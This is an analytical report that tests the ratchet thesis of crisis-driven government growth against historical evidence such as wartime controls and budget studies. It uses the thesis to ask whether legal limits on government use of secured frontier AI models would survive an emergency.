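# The crisis ratchet in government power and what it predicts for AI security firewalls

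## Government help in securing AI models, and the limit meant to go with it

The ratchet thesis is the claim that state power rises in a crisis and afterwards falls only part of the way back. It is named after a toothed wheel with a catch that lets it turn only one way. Scholars have debated the idea mostly by studying wars and depressions, and the economic historian Robert Higgs gave it its best-known form. It now also applies to the protection of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Foreign intelligence services want to steal these systems, and the companies that build them have an obvious ally in their own government's intelligence service. But guarding such a system brings the agency close to a tool it would like to use. One answer is to pair the help with a legal limit that allows the government to protect the system but not to exploit it. How long that limit would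 hold in an emergency is uncertain, and most of the evidence has to come from how crises affected older limits on state power.

### What there is to steal

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defines a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its time. The core of such a model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, stored in a file. During training, computers repeatedly run text through the model, measure how far its output is from the target, and adjust each number in the direction that would have reduced the error. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's knowledge and without paying for the training. The developer's safety rules may not stay in force either. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) considers it obvious that bad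 actors who obtain a model's weights will remove its guardrails.

Algorithmic know-how is worth stealing too. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A company can lock its weights on a few servers, but its know-how is spread across documents, chat messages and employees' memories, so protecting it requires monitoring people as well as machines.

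### Why a company may be unable to do it alone

RAND's 2024 report sorted defenses into five security levels, matched to attackers ranging from amateurs to the strongest states. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes the top level as one that could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by an institution with state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of what is publicly known. Few companies have had to plan for such an attacker.

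In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) doubt that AI developers can secure their models without government help. The argument that they can is respectable, since developers are rich, employ excellent engineers and have every commercial reason to protect their property. But laboratories are racing each other, and one that slows down for security may lose to one that does not. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that each further layer of protection costs much more than the last, while much of the benefit goes to the country at large. Developers also cannot buy some of what they need, such as access to classified intercepts or checks of job applicants against an intelligence service's files.

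Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has conceded that the higher levels of protection may be out of reach for one company. Its announcement of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the 2026 revision of its safety rules, cited RAND's judgment that robust protection against states is "currently not possible" and will take help from the national security community. Anthropic has some interest in saying this, since it excuses the company from an expensive duty. The technical obstacle has also shrunk. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that builders could put up a top-level facility today with proven technology. But the design is for inference, which means running a finished model, and it assumes fixed software, few connections and restricted entry. Those conditions would be hard to reconcile with daily research. So the need for government help looks real against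 the strongest states and for the most sensitive work, and much weaker against ordinary criminals.

### What the help consists of

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, directs US defense, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with "willing" companies. These may cover threat intelligence, joint attack exercises, personnel vetting, shared security research and data center protection. In December the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and defends sensitive government networks, said that it was collaborating with AI laboratories against foreign services "actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, 2026).

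Threat intelligence is information about who is attacking and how. In September, for example, the NSA (2026) and other bodies publicly warned that China-based companies were distilling American frontier models, or training their own models on the American models' answers. Most such intelligence would be shared privately. Mitch and colleagues sketch a loop in which intelligence officers write a declassified extract about, say, a phishing campaign, and a lead agency passes it to the laboratories. The laboratories then search their own systems for traces, and their findings go back to the intelligence agencies. One person from industry complained to Mitch and colleagues that the government sends too much technical detail that firms can get for themselves and too few of the broad assessments that executives need.

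Vetting can go as far as a full security clearance, after which the government keeps checking the person against criminal, financial and terrorism databases. Only US citizens qualify, which is awkward for laboratories that depend on foreign-born researchers. In a lighter version, a company submits names and the government returns a pass or fail for each. The chemical industry once had to screen staff against a terrorist watchlist in this way, and the program found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism who had sought access to chemical plants. Either version gives the state some influence over who works on the most advanced models.

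To test a network's defenses, a friendly team, usually called a red team, attacks it as an enemy would. Government teams can use classified reports to copy the methods of Chinese or Russian intelligence services, and they can spend longer on each test. One team from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency spent eight months on a single civilian agency, while commercial tests typically last two or three. Mitch and colleagues note that laboratories may hesitate to let such teams in, both to protect trade secrets and customers' data and because any weakness the team finds may invite more government scrutiny.

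Protected sites take the longest to build. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* starts with buildings and hardware because a company that wants to reach the top security level by 2028 or 2029 has to begin now. It bases its physical rules on those for rooms that hold classified intelligence. *AI Security Priorities* goes further and calls for facilities at secure locations with no connection to outside networks, which it says only a government can supply. At such a site, the government might control the gate, the guards and perhaps the power supply.

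### The argument about soft nationalization

Government help in securing AI models fits a forecast that some writers on AI policy made in 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* had predicted that Washington would gather frontier research into a single state project, modeled on the one that built the atomic bomb. These writers replied that it would not need to. They expected the government to want control, because American companies lead the field, advanced AI matters for military power, and staying ahead of China is a high priority. But they argued that taking ownership of firms worth trillions of dollars would provoke a huge legal fight and might end the competition that had produced the lead. It would be easier to add controls one at a time as worries grew, such as reporting duties, inspections, officials stationed in laboratories, approval of large training runs, and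 seats on boards. They called this soft nationalization and expected the line between regulation and ownership to blur.

Two years later the forecast looks partly right. Officials have become much more involved, and in 2026 they had a say in the release of some models. The main arrangements are formally voluntary, however, and the June executive order on model testing even forbids a compulsory licensing system, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The argument also explains why a government would use the levers in a crisis but doesn't do much to explain whether it would give them up afterwards. The ratchet thesis is an attempt to fill that gap.

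### The firewall

In this report, a firewall is a rule that lets the government help secure an AI model but not use it beyond stated purposes. Technical controls may or may not back the rule. (Computer engineers also use the word for a filter on network traffic.) A secured model is a frontier model whose weights are protected from theft, in this case with government help. Under a firewall, an agency may inspect the data center that houses the model, watch the network for intruders and test the locks, but it may not run the model to search the population's messages for suspects.

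The firewall is difficult to maintain because guarding a model requires much the same access as using it. Defenders need to see the traffic and get into the machines. One of the strongest protections RAND lists is a team that periodically tries to break in and steal the weights. If the team succeeds, it is briefly able to do what the firewall forbids.

A firewall also doesn't stop an agency from being a customer. "We want access to all the models," the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August. Defense One pointed out that "access" might mean using a model through a service that the company controls, running a version inside a government environment, or using it to test the security of classified networks. A company can see and cut off the first kind of use, but it may see nothing once a copy runs on the government's own machines. A firewall therefore has to specify the permitted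 uses, and someone outside the agency has to be able to tell whether the agency keeps to them.

### What can hold the line

A statute is the most formal support for such a limit. Only the legislature can repeal it, and courts can enforce it if someone has standing to sue. A presidential directive is much weaker. The White House memorandum bars "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but this forbids only what some other rule already forbids, so it changes whenever that rule does. By its own terms, the memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. Its published text promises companies help with security and sets no separate limit on what the helpers may do with the access they gain, although a classified annex might. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails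 on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays only lip service to civil liberties. Directives are also easy to rescind. With one sentence in this memorandum, a new president rescinded the memorandum of October 2024 and the guidance attached to it, without any emergency.

A contract can be more exact than a statute because the company can specify which uses it allows. The company can also withdraw service if the agency breaks the terms. But a contract binds only its parties, one of which is the government. The same memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable a system the armed forces depend on, which would take away the company's main remedy. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 grew out of terms of this kind.

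Technical separation makes the forbidden act difficult as well as illegal. RAND's secure data center relies on strict partitions and on data diodes, devices that physically let information flow in only one direction. RAND designed these against foreign spies, but a similar arrangement could in principle restrain the agency guarding the model. A diode could carry security logs out to the agency without letting it query the model. The building's owner could eventually rebuild the system, but that would take weeks and leave traces, while a lawyer can secretly reinterpret a rule in an afternoon.

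Custom is what people do because their profession expects it. Kosiba appealed to it when he said that a human would always "double-, triple-check" that the agency's use of AI complied with the law. Custom can be strong, and it covers cases that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. But outsiders can hardly observe it, and it depends on who holds the posts.

### Two worries about a crisis

AI companies most need government help with security when officials are most likely to cross the firewall that limits that help. Suppose a war begins, and in the same week a hostile intelligence service gets into an AI lab's network. The company asks for all the help it can get, and officers arrive with broad access. Elsewhere in the government, someone wants a very capable model to read through domestic messages for signs of sabotage. The model, the chips and the cleared staff are already in one building,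 so the firewall is the only obstacle, and few officials will want to defend it.

The NSA's roles were already mixing in 2026. It defends the laboratories, wants their models, and influences what the laboratories may do. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the agency scrutinizes unreleased models and occasionally slows them, and that the administration had asked laboratories to pause work on mathematics that might help break encryption, partly for fear that China would steal it. The agency denies that it is slowing technology down. The Straits Times (2026), in *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, interpreted the agency's statement as a response to such reports. None of this shows an agency using a model against its developer's terms. But fear of theft became a reason to steer research, which shows that function creep, the spread of a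 power from its first purpose to others, is a practical possibility.

The opposite worry, that a limit can block a needed defense and lead to deaths or a lost war, deserves equal weight. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for spy agencies not to have early access to models useful for hacking and cyberdefense, in Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). Zelikow and colleagues argue in more detail that an enemy may build weapons with AI that no company's safety test anticipates, and that work on countermeasures may require combining a frontier model with classified data that only governments hold. A firewall whose list of purposes omitted that work would stop it until somebody changed the list. Government access to models has been interrupted before, when parts of the NSA temporarily lost access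 to Mythos 5 during a dispute over export controls. Mythos 5 is one of a line of Anthropic models that the agency uses to test the defenses of military networks.

Both worries are sound, but they conflict. If a firewall has no exception for emergencies, officials will be tempted to break it in the first serious one, but a wide exception would leave little forbidden. Much depends on whether a government can use a narrow exception and then give it up, and past emergencies offer some evidence on this.

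### Four outcomes

A limit can meet a crisis in four ways, and every case from here on gets one or more of these labels.

| Outcome | The rule | The practice | At the data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasts | Stays in force | Agencies obey it although they have reason not to | Officials want the model for domestic surveillance and do not get it |
| Bends | Stays, with new exceptions, waivers or readings | Agencies do part of what it forbade | A secret order lets analysts run the model on one class of messages |
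| Falls | Disappears, or survives as a text that nobody applies | Agencies act as if there were no limit | Analysts run the model on whatever they choose |
| Is restored | Returns after it bent or fell | Agencies give up the forbidden use | Congress bans the use again and the analysts lose their access |

Some cases will be hard to classify. A limit that has not faced a crisis counts as untested, not as having lasted. If the original rule contained an emergency exception, and officials used it within its terms and stopped on time, the limit lasted. If they stretched the exception or kept using it after the emergency, the limit bent. A limit is restored only when both law and practice return to what they were, because a legislature can reenact an old text while agencies carry on under some other authority. The ratchet thesis predicts partial restoration, so each case has to record what came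 back and what did not. None of the labels implies that the limit was wise or unwise. Because agencies often violate such limits in secret, a limit may seem to last for decades until someone opens the files, so judgments about the cases of 2026 are less secure than those about 1917 or 1945.

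## The ratchet thesis, its critics and the statistical tests

The idea that limits on government power return only in part after a crisis comes mainly from Robert Higgs's *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). Higgs asked how an American government that once left most economic decisions to private parties came to regulate wages, farming, credit and foreign trade. He argued that it gained most of its new authority in a few bursts, during the two world wars and the Great Depression, and then kept much of it. Many economists had taken the growth of government for granted as something that happens in every rich industrial country. *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* (Hall and Yonk, 2025) introduces a set of papers that apply Higgs's argument to nuclear weapons, Covid-19 vaccines and relations between the United States and China.

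### Five stages of a crisis

In Higgs's model, each episode has five stages. During normality, government grows slowly for reasons unrelated to emergencies. When a war or a slump begins, it expands quickly. It then stays large for as long as the crisis lasts, a stage Higgs calls maturity. During the retrenchment that follows, government gives up powers, staff and money, but does not return to its earlier level. Slow growth then resumes from the higher level, which is the new normality before the next crisis.

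Higgs judges whether a retrenchment stops short by comparing government with the path it would have followed without the crisis. Suppose an index of government's size stands at 100 and normally grows by 2 percent a year, so that it would reach about 122 after ten years without a crisis. If the index falls back only to 130 after a ten-year crisis, there has been a ratchet. A fall to 115 would not count as one, even though government would still be larger than before the crisis. The gap also has to last. If it closed after twenty years, the crisis would have had a long but temporary effect.

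Nobody can observe how government would have grown without the crisis, so researchers usually extend the pre-crisis trend. Higgs warned that even this trend may depend on crises. People used to wartime taxes were perhaps more willing to pay for the welfare state, and without the wars the slow growth might have faded. Legal limits are easier to judge because a rule such as a ban on opening citizens' mail has no growth trend to extend. Unless the ban was already about to be repealed, researchers can compare what agencies were allowed to do before and after the crisis.

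### Why powers grow and why they stay

Higgs distinguishes a large budget from wide authority. A government can fight a war by hiring soldiers and buying steel at market prices, which is expensive but requires no new powers. In the twentieth century, governments instead drafted the soldiers and told the mills whom to supply. Higgs thinks they did so largely to hide the cost, since voters can see a tax more easily than what a conscript loses by serving for low pay, which no budget records. Emergencies also free officials from the usual scrutiny, because the public wants fast action and few outsiders know enough to object.

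The common reply is that markets are too slow for a war. Higgs answered that anything a government obtains by command was physically possible to supply, so the question is whether taxpayers would have paid the market price for it. He conceded that the price might sometimes exceed what a government could raise in taxes. Concealing the cost is therefore one plausible motive among several, and it is hard to separate from haste.

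Higgs's account of why governments keep powers after a crisis has three parts. One is that an agency started in a crisis soon has expertise, and staff and clients who would lose if it closed, while the cost of keeping it is spread thinly over everyone else. Other scholars had already given this explanation. Higgs accepted it but thought it too narrow, because it can't explain why courts change their reading of the Constitution.

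He also looked at laws and court rulings, which can go unused for years. A wartime law of 1917 let the president control dealings in gold and foreign currency, and Franklin Roosevelt used it in peacetime, in March 1933, to close the banks. In 1917 the Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, a law that in effect raised railroad workers' wages to prevent a national strike. In 1934 the Court relied on that ruling to let Minnesota delay mortgage foreclosures. Neither power would have shown up in figures for federal spending and employment in the 1920s.

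Higgs gave most weight to changes in belief. Officials learn to run controls more smoothly, so the controls annoy people less. Opponents warn of tyranny, but elections take place on schedule and churches stay open, so the warnings lose credibility. Some people build careers inside the new system and come to think well of it. When the next crisis arrives, the public accepts similar measures sooner. Higgs compared this with manufacturers who adopt machines, learn how to improve them and stop learning about handwork.

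But a crisis can also teach people that controls are clumsy and unfair. Higgs acknowledged this and left historians to find out which lesson had prevailed in each case. The most important part of his theory therefore doesn't predict whether a given limit on government power will be restored.

### Taxes and wars in Britain

The economists Peacock and Wiseman (1961) had found a similar pattern in British budgets a generation earlier. In *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom*, they calculated that government spending rose from 9 percent of national product in 1890 to 37 percent in 1955. Spending peaked around wars or preparations for war, in 1900, 1918, 1943 and 1952, and levelled off between the peaks, each time at a higher level than before.

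Peacock and Wiseman explained the jumps by voters' tolerance for taxes. In quiet times people have fairly fixed ideas about how much tax is acceptable, which keeps governments from spending as much as they would like. During a war, people accept taxes they would have refused before. Once it ends, the taxes are familiar and the government can spend the money on something else. They called this the displacement effect and compared it to saddling a horse, where the hard part is getting the saddle on.

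They also described an inspection effect, in which a war forces a country to examine its social conditions. The Napoleonic Wars exposed how badly Britain schooled its poor. In the Second World War, bombing made it necessary to replace the voluntary hospital services, and the National Health Service grew out of that arrangement and the public's wish to keep it. Critics of the ratchet thesis have emphasized cases like this, in which a power outlasts the crisis because most people want it to.

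The two economists concluded that war costs alone could not explain the plateaus. In the chapter *War-Related and Defense Expenditures*, they took government spending and subtracted interest on the national debt, war pensions, compensation for war damage and finally all defense spending. The remaining spending per person, in 1900 prices, still rose across each war, from £3.9 in 1910 to £5.1 in 1920 and from £9.7 in 1938 to £15.5 in 1950.

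Their figures don't fit that conclusion neatly. Between 1920 and 1938, with no major war, the same civil spending rose from £5.1 to £9.7, or about 3.6 percent a year, compared with 2.7 percent across the First World War and 4 percent across the Second. Without the military items, spending between the wars looks more like a rise than a plateau. Peacock and Wiseman themselves denied that upheavals always leave a lasting increase.

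### The case against a ratchet

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American lawyers argued over how far judges should defer to the president in an emergency. Opponents said that deference in a crisis does damage that outlasts the crisis. Posner and Vermeule's *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003) defended deference and attacked the ratchet theory behind this objection.

Posner and Vermeule's main complaint is that the ratchet theory lacks a mechanism. A legislature can withdraw a power it has granted, and a court can reverse a ruling that allowed it, so proponents of the theory have to explain what stops them. Posner and Vermeule add that the theory makes implausible assumptions about the people who consent to emergency powers. If governments never fully give up such powers, sensible citizens should notice this after an emergency or two and bargain harder in the next.

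Posner and Vermeule think long-term changes in technology and population are a more plausible explanation for the growth of executive power. For example, a country that may have only minutes' warning of a missile attack needs someone who can decide within minutes, whether or not it has ever declared an emergency. Some of the figures that Hall and Yonk cite for the growth of government fit this view better than their own. Federal employment rose from 1.9 million in 1950 to 3 million in 2024, more slowly than the population. Employment in local governments, which run schools and do not fight wars, rose from 3.5 million in 1955 to nearly 15 million. Employee numbers are a poor measure of presidential power, but they do show that much of government grew for reasons other than emergencies.

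Believers in the ratchet also tend to overlook the growth of individual rights. If each crisis left Americans with fewer protections than the last, they should have very few by now. Posner and Vermeule also reject the optimistic theory that a series of emergencies ratchets a country toward liberty. Finally, they doubt that a ratchet would be bad if it existed, since it might move a country away from a bad state of affairs.

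Mark Tushnet, a constitutional scholar, responded to them in *Issues of Method in Analyzing the Policy Response to Emergencies* (2004) by pointing to two ways an emergency can change policy. It can bring new information, such as that hijackers are willing to die. It can also loosen the constraints on officials who already wanted a measure but could not get it adopted. Tushnet was uneasy about the second because politicians may exploit frightened people's errors in reasoning.

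Posner and Vermeule (2004) replied in *Emergencies and Political Change*, accepting both points but interpreting them optimistically. They wrote that the Civil War led to the end of slavery, that the Depression led to Social Security and labor regulation, and that women gained the vote after the First World War. They argued that politicians use tricks in quiet times too, and that there is no reason to think they use them for worse ends in an emergency. They concluded that judges should not stand in the way.

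Anyone who makes this reply accepts that emergencies can leave permanent additions to the state, because Social Security is a federal program that began in an emergency and never ended. The remaining dispute is whether the additions are good. The reply also suggests the missing mechanism. Posner and Vermeule remark that the status quo is always hard to change, and that emergencies make it easier for a while. If so, a power that becomes law during an emergency is hard to remove once normal politics returns, because it is now the status quo. In the United States, a president who values the power can veto its repeal and needs only a little over a third of one chamber of Congress to sustain the veto.

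This catch would protect a new right as firmly as a new power. A sunset, a date on which a law expires unless the legislature renews it, could release the catch by putting the burden on those who want to keep the power. A scandal might also release it by making the status quo easy to change again, as the original emergency did.

The point about consent is weaker than it looks, because people in danger may knowingly accept a bad long-term bargain, especially if the harm will fall mostly on others. Some do negotiate limits, such as sunset clauses. The growth of rights is compatible with a ratchet in one area of law. Defendants in ordinary criminal trials can gain protections during the same decades that targets of intelligence surveillance lose them. Posner and Vermeule's argument about long trends is the strongest. It implies that a power's survival after a crisis proves little unless we also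 ask whether the government would have acquired it anyway.

### What the spending figures show

Economists have tested the ratchet thesis with long series of budget data. Holcombe (1993), in *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, examined US federal spending since 1800. Holcombe allowed for war-related spending, much as Peacock and Wiseman had done, and for serial correlation, the tendency of each year's budget to resemble the previous year's. Serial correlation can make a single shock look like a permanent step because its effect fades slowly. After these corrections, only the First World War and the Depression stood out clearly, although the uncorrected data also appear to show ratchets after the Civil War and the Second World War. The First World War and the Depression both fell close to a general acceleration of federal spending early in the twentieth century,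 and Holcombe thought this acceleration was what needed explaining.

Henry and Olekalns (2010), in *Peacock and Wiseman's displacement hypothesis*, searched British government spending as a share of national income back to 1836 for structural breaks, which are dates when a series starts to behave differently. They found four. The displacement effect requires breaks to coincide with major social upheavals, but only two did, so something besides upheaval can shift British spending just as abruptly.

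Durevall and Henrekson (2010), in *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-run Government Expenditure*, used the longest records, from 1800 to 2006 for Sweden and from 1830 to 2006 for the United Kingdom. They first plotted each country's spending share against its previous peak. If crises displace spending, the share should jump in a crisis and then stay up. In Sweden this happened only with the First World War, in which the country did not fight. In Britain it clearly happened after the First World War, but it appears after the Second only if the rising trend is ignored. British spending fell sharply after the Crimean War, and in both countries the share was lower in the early 1910s than in the first half of the nineteenth century. Sweden's share peaked again in the economic crises of 1982 and 1993 and declined after each.

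They also tested a version of the ratchet that concerns recessions. When incomes fall, a government finds it hard to cut its plans, so spending rises as a share of the economy. In the following boom, the share should decline again, but by less. In simplified form, their equation is:

share this year = a + c × (share last year) + p × (boom) + n × (slump) + error

The spending share is in logarithms. "Boom" is the amount by which income per person exceeds its trend, and "slump" is the shortfall, entered as a negative number. If spending cushions the economy, p and n are both negative, and a ratchet requires n to be more negative than p. With invented values of −0.2 for p and −0.6 for n, a slump of 5 percent raises the spending share by 3 percent, and an equal boom lowers it by only 1 percent. Over many such cycles, a government could become very large without anyone deciding that it should.

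Most of the asymmetry that Durevall and Henrekson found disappeared in the full equation, which also includes the previous year's booms and slumps. They found no ratchet in Sweden before 1914. Between the wars, the gap between the two effects in Sweden was large but not statistically significant, and it was estimated from only fourteen years of data. The British gap in the same period was significant. The strongest result came from Britain after 1948, where the asymmetry accounted for about 70 percent of the growth in the spending share up to 1984. But that growth came from fast increases in good years, whereas a ratchet requires increases in bad ones. They concluded that the ratchet effect is not a general cause of growth in government spending.

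They also found problems with its main rival, the nineteenth-century economist Adolph Wagner's claim that government takes a growing share of the economy as a country becomes richer. The claim held from about 1860 to 1913 and from 1920 to the 1970s, but not afterwards. They found a stable relation between income and spending from 1920 to 2006 only after accounting for how many people were too young or too old to work. This gives some support to Posner and Vermeule's emphasis on population, at least for government spending.

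One American result is more favorable to Higgs. Durevall and Henrekson report that the economist Brian Goff found in US data for 1889 to 1995 that shocks to government spending last a long time, particularly after 1930. They object that persistence alone does not establish a ratchet, because if upward and downward shocks are equally large and equally common, spending will drift up and down with no tendency to grow.

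In several of these studies, government spending stayed higher after the First World War, and in the United States it also stayed higher after the Depression. The evidence for the other crises is doubtful or negative. One or two events cannot show whether crises generally leave spending higher. Governments may have been able to keep what they gained in 1914–1918 only because the income tax, the mass electorate and the mass army all arrived within a few decades of each other.

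### Higgs's answer to the economists

Higgs thinks the economists tested something he had not claimed. In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, he complained that they treat crises as outliers to remove, reject a theory unless it fits every country in every period, and above all confuse the growth of government with the growth of spending. He also meant growth in government's scope and power, for which there is no convenient data series.

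As an example, Higgs cites a passage in Godfrey Hodgson's biography of Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war from 1940 to 1945. Hodgson wrote that wartime service gave a generation of ambitious Americans "a taste for power", along with contacts and attitudes that they took back to their law firms and universities. Some of them later ran American foreign policy in the Cold War. This legacy would not appear in any budget, and Higgs considers legacies of this kind the most important.

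He is right that spending is a poor measure of government power. A law that permits secret surveillance may cost almost nothing, and a government could abolish the firewall around an AI model without spending a dollar. Neither change would show up in spending data. His account of wartime expansion supports this point, since governments resort to orders partly to keep costs out of the budget. The failed tests are therefore evidence against a ratchet in spending but provide little evidence about a ratchet in legal powers.

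But his answer makes the theory harder to refute. If attitudes and friendships count as the residue of a crisis, a determined researcher will always find some. Higgs also confines the claim to the United States since the Progressive Era, the reform period of the early twentieth century, when he thinks the necessary beliefs took hold. The Swedish figures and evidence from the nineteenth century therefore do not count against the theory, but it now covers only one country in one period. Specific legal limits would provide a better test, because they cover more than spending and are more definite than attitudes. They have texts and dates, and researchers can often find out whether agencies obeyed them.

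### Emergencies and the decline of democracies

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) is the one large statistical study of emergency powers themselves. It used data on sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 percent more likely to erode while under a state of emergency. This is a relative increase, so if the risk were 4 percent without an emergency, it would be 7 percent with one, and most emergencies could still pass without lasting harm.

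The authors see states of emergency as ideal tools for leaders who want to weaken democratic institutions while appearing to follow the constitution. That may be so, but the correlation could arise in other ways. A civil war or financial collapse can lead a government to declare an emergency and also damage democracy directly. A leader who already intends to jail opponents may declare an emergency first, and might have found another pretext if the constitution had not offered this one. Countries with weak courts may be prone to both emergencies and democratic decline. Measurement is also a problem, because an emergency usually restricts assembly or the press, and any index that counts those freedoms will fall even if the government lifts every restriction a month later.

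Comparing countries that faced similar dangers but differed in whether they declared an emergency would help separate these explanations. Even a proven causal effect would mostly concern the expansion stage of Higgs's model, while the ratchet thesis is about what happens after the emergency. A higher risk of erosion during an emergency doesn't show how much of the loss is permanent.

### A strong and a weak version

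People who invoke the ratchet may mean that a limit removed in a crisis never returns (the strong version) or that it returns late and only in part (the weak version). Higgs's model requires only the weak version, since it includes a real retrenchment. The strong version is more common in political argument, where people use it to warn against giving up anything.

One complete restoration of a limit, in law and in practice, is enough to refute the strong version as a general rule. The weak version is harder to test because almost any outcome can look late and partial to someone who expected better. It becomes testable if researchers record, for each case, how many years after the emergency the limit returned and what agencies could still do then that they could not do before the emergency. A prompt and complete return would count against the weak version, as would a limit that lasted through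 a crisis in which officials had strong reasons to break it.

Some emergencies have no clear end from which to count. One of the papers that Hall and Yonk introduce describes the rivalry between the United States and China as a double ratchet, in which each government's expansion is a crisis for the other, and finds fewer chances for either to scale back. A threat to AI laboratories from foreign intelligence services could last just as long. In such cases, the question has to be whether the limit returned at all and, if so, what restored it.

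A handful of cases is too few to estimate a rate, such as the share of limits that return within ten years. Well-known cases also tend to be those in which something went wrong, because historians rarely write about limits that survive a crisis. But unlike budget series, cases can show how a limit came back, which matters to anyone drafting a firewall. If the strong version were true, an AI company would have to treat any access it granted in an emergency as permanent, but if only the weak version is true, the company has reason to decide in advance when the access ends and who has to act to extend it.

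## American war mobilization from 1917 to the Defense Production Act

The American record of the two world wars is a strong test of whether wartime powers survive. Before April 1917, the limit on government control of the economy was broad and mostly unwritten. Private owners ran the railroads, factories and telephone lines, and markets set most prices and wages. The government overrode that limit in both wars, then gave back most of what it had taken, usually within two years or so of the end of the fighting. But it kept several laws that later presidents used for quite different purposes.

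### The controls and how they ended

In December 1917, with loaded freight cars backed up behind the Atlantic ports, President Woodrow Wilson took over the railroads. A federal director ran them as a single system and paid the owners a rent based on their recent profits. The law that returned the lines to their owners in March 1920 also gave the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, new powers over minimum rates, share issues and the building of new track. Government operation had ended, but the owners were more tightly regulated than before the war. The commission had been gaining powers since 1906, though, and might have acquired these without a war.

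The War Industries Board decided who received scarce materials by ranking orders. A steel mill had to fill a high-ranked order for shells before a low-ranked one for car bodies. Congress had never given the board clear authority to do this. When carmakers resisted cutting production in 1918, the board's chairman, Bernard Baruch, threatened to stop their coal, steel and freight cars. The board closed within two months of the armistice, but its methods reappeared in 1933, when Franklin Roosevelt chose Hugh Johnson, who had represented the Army on the board, to run the National Recovery Administration. The new agency organized whole industries under codes until the Supreme Court struck down its powers in 1935.

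Some wartime laws outlived the fighting by more than two years. In the autumn of 1919 the attorney general used the Lever Act, a 1917 law on food and fuel, to win a court order against striking coal miners. The Sedition Act of 1918 amended the Espionage Act of 1917 to make "disloyal" language about the government a crime. Congress repealed the 1918 amendments in the winter of 1920–21, but the Espionage Act is still in force.

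| Control | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of factory orders (War Industries Board) | July 1917 | January 1919 |
| Food and fuel (Lever Act) | August 1917 | Most controls by 1920, the law in March 1921 |
| Railroads | December 1917 | March 1920 |
| Telephones and telegraphs | August 1918 | July 1919 |
| Censorship of foreign mail and cables | December 1941 | August 1945, the office in November |
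| Materials and factory output (War Production Board) | January 1942 | November 1945, a few controls in 1947 |
| Labor disputes (National War Labor Board) | January 1942 | December 1945 |
| Prices (Office of Price Administration) | January 1942 | Most controls in November 1946, the agency in May 1947 |

In April 1942, during the Second World War, the Office of Price Administration barred most sellers from charging more than their highest price in March. President Harry Truman wanted to keep price controls for a while after the war, but the law authorizing them was due to expire. In June 1946 Congress passed a renewal that he vetoed as too weak. The controls lapsed and food prices jumped. Congress revived the controls in July, ranchers withheld their cattle, and butchers ran short of meat just before the midterm elections. Truman freed meat prices in October and nearly all others on 9 November,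 four days after his party lost control of Congress.

Congress lifted the limit on price control in 1942, and by 1947 Truman and Congress had restored it, except for rents and a few foods. Higgs's *Government Growth* cites New York City's rent control as a surviving example, which is fair, but it is a small remnant of a system that once covered most of what Americans bought. Conscription fits the ratchet thesis better. Congress let the draft expire in March 1947 but brought it back in June 1948, and the government kept drafting men until 1973.

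### Spending and taxes

In the government's historical budget tables, federal spending was a little under 10 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) in fiscal year 1940. It stayed above 40 percent from 1943 to 1945 and had fallen to between 11 and 12 percent by 1948. By 1953, during the Korean War, it had climbed to about 20 percent, and it has never returned to its 1940 level. Most of the lasting increase thus came after the postwar cuts, from the Cold War and later from social programs. Higgs's totals for all levels of government, 19.7 percent of GDP in 1937 and 27 percent in 1960, don't show the low point in between.

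The First World War left a clearer lasting increase in federal spending. Holcombe (1996), in *The Growth of the Federal Government in the 1920s*, subtracted military spending, veterans' benefits and interest from the federal budget. The remainder, in 1990 dollars, was $27 per person in 1915 and $518 in 1918. It never fell below $70 in the 1920s, more than double the prewar figure. But it grew by 27 percent between 1924 and 1929, under presidents with a reputation for thrift. That growth fits the longer acceleration Holcombe had already pointed to, which would account for part of the difference between prewar and postwar spending.

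The income tax changed permanently. Its top rate was 7 percent in 1913, reached 77 percent during the First World War and fell only to 25 percent in 1925. About four million Americans owed the tax in 1939, and more than forty million did by 1945. Most of them paid through deductions from their wages, which Congress introduced in 1943 and never ended.

### Section 5(b), from enemy gold to American banks

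Roosevelt closed the banks in 1933 under the Trading with the Enemy Act, which Congress had passed in October 1917, mainly to keep money and goods from reaching Germany. Section 5(b), which covered gold and foreign exchange, excluded credit transactions wholly inside the United States. In 1918 Congress extended the section to gold hoarding. In March 1921 it ended most of the war statutes by joint resolution but exempted this act.

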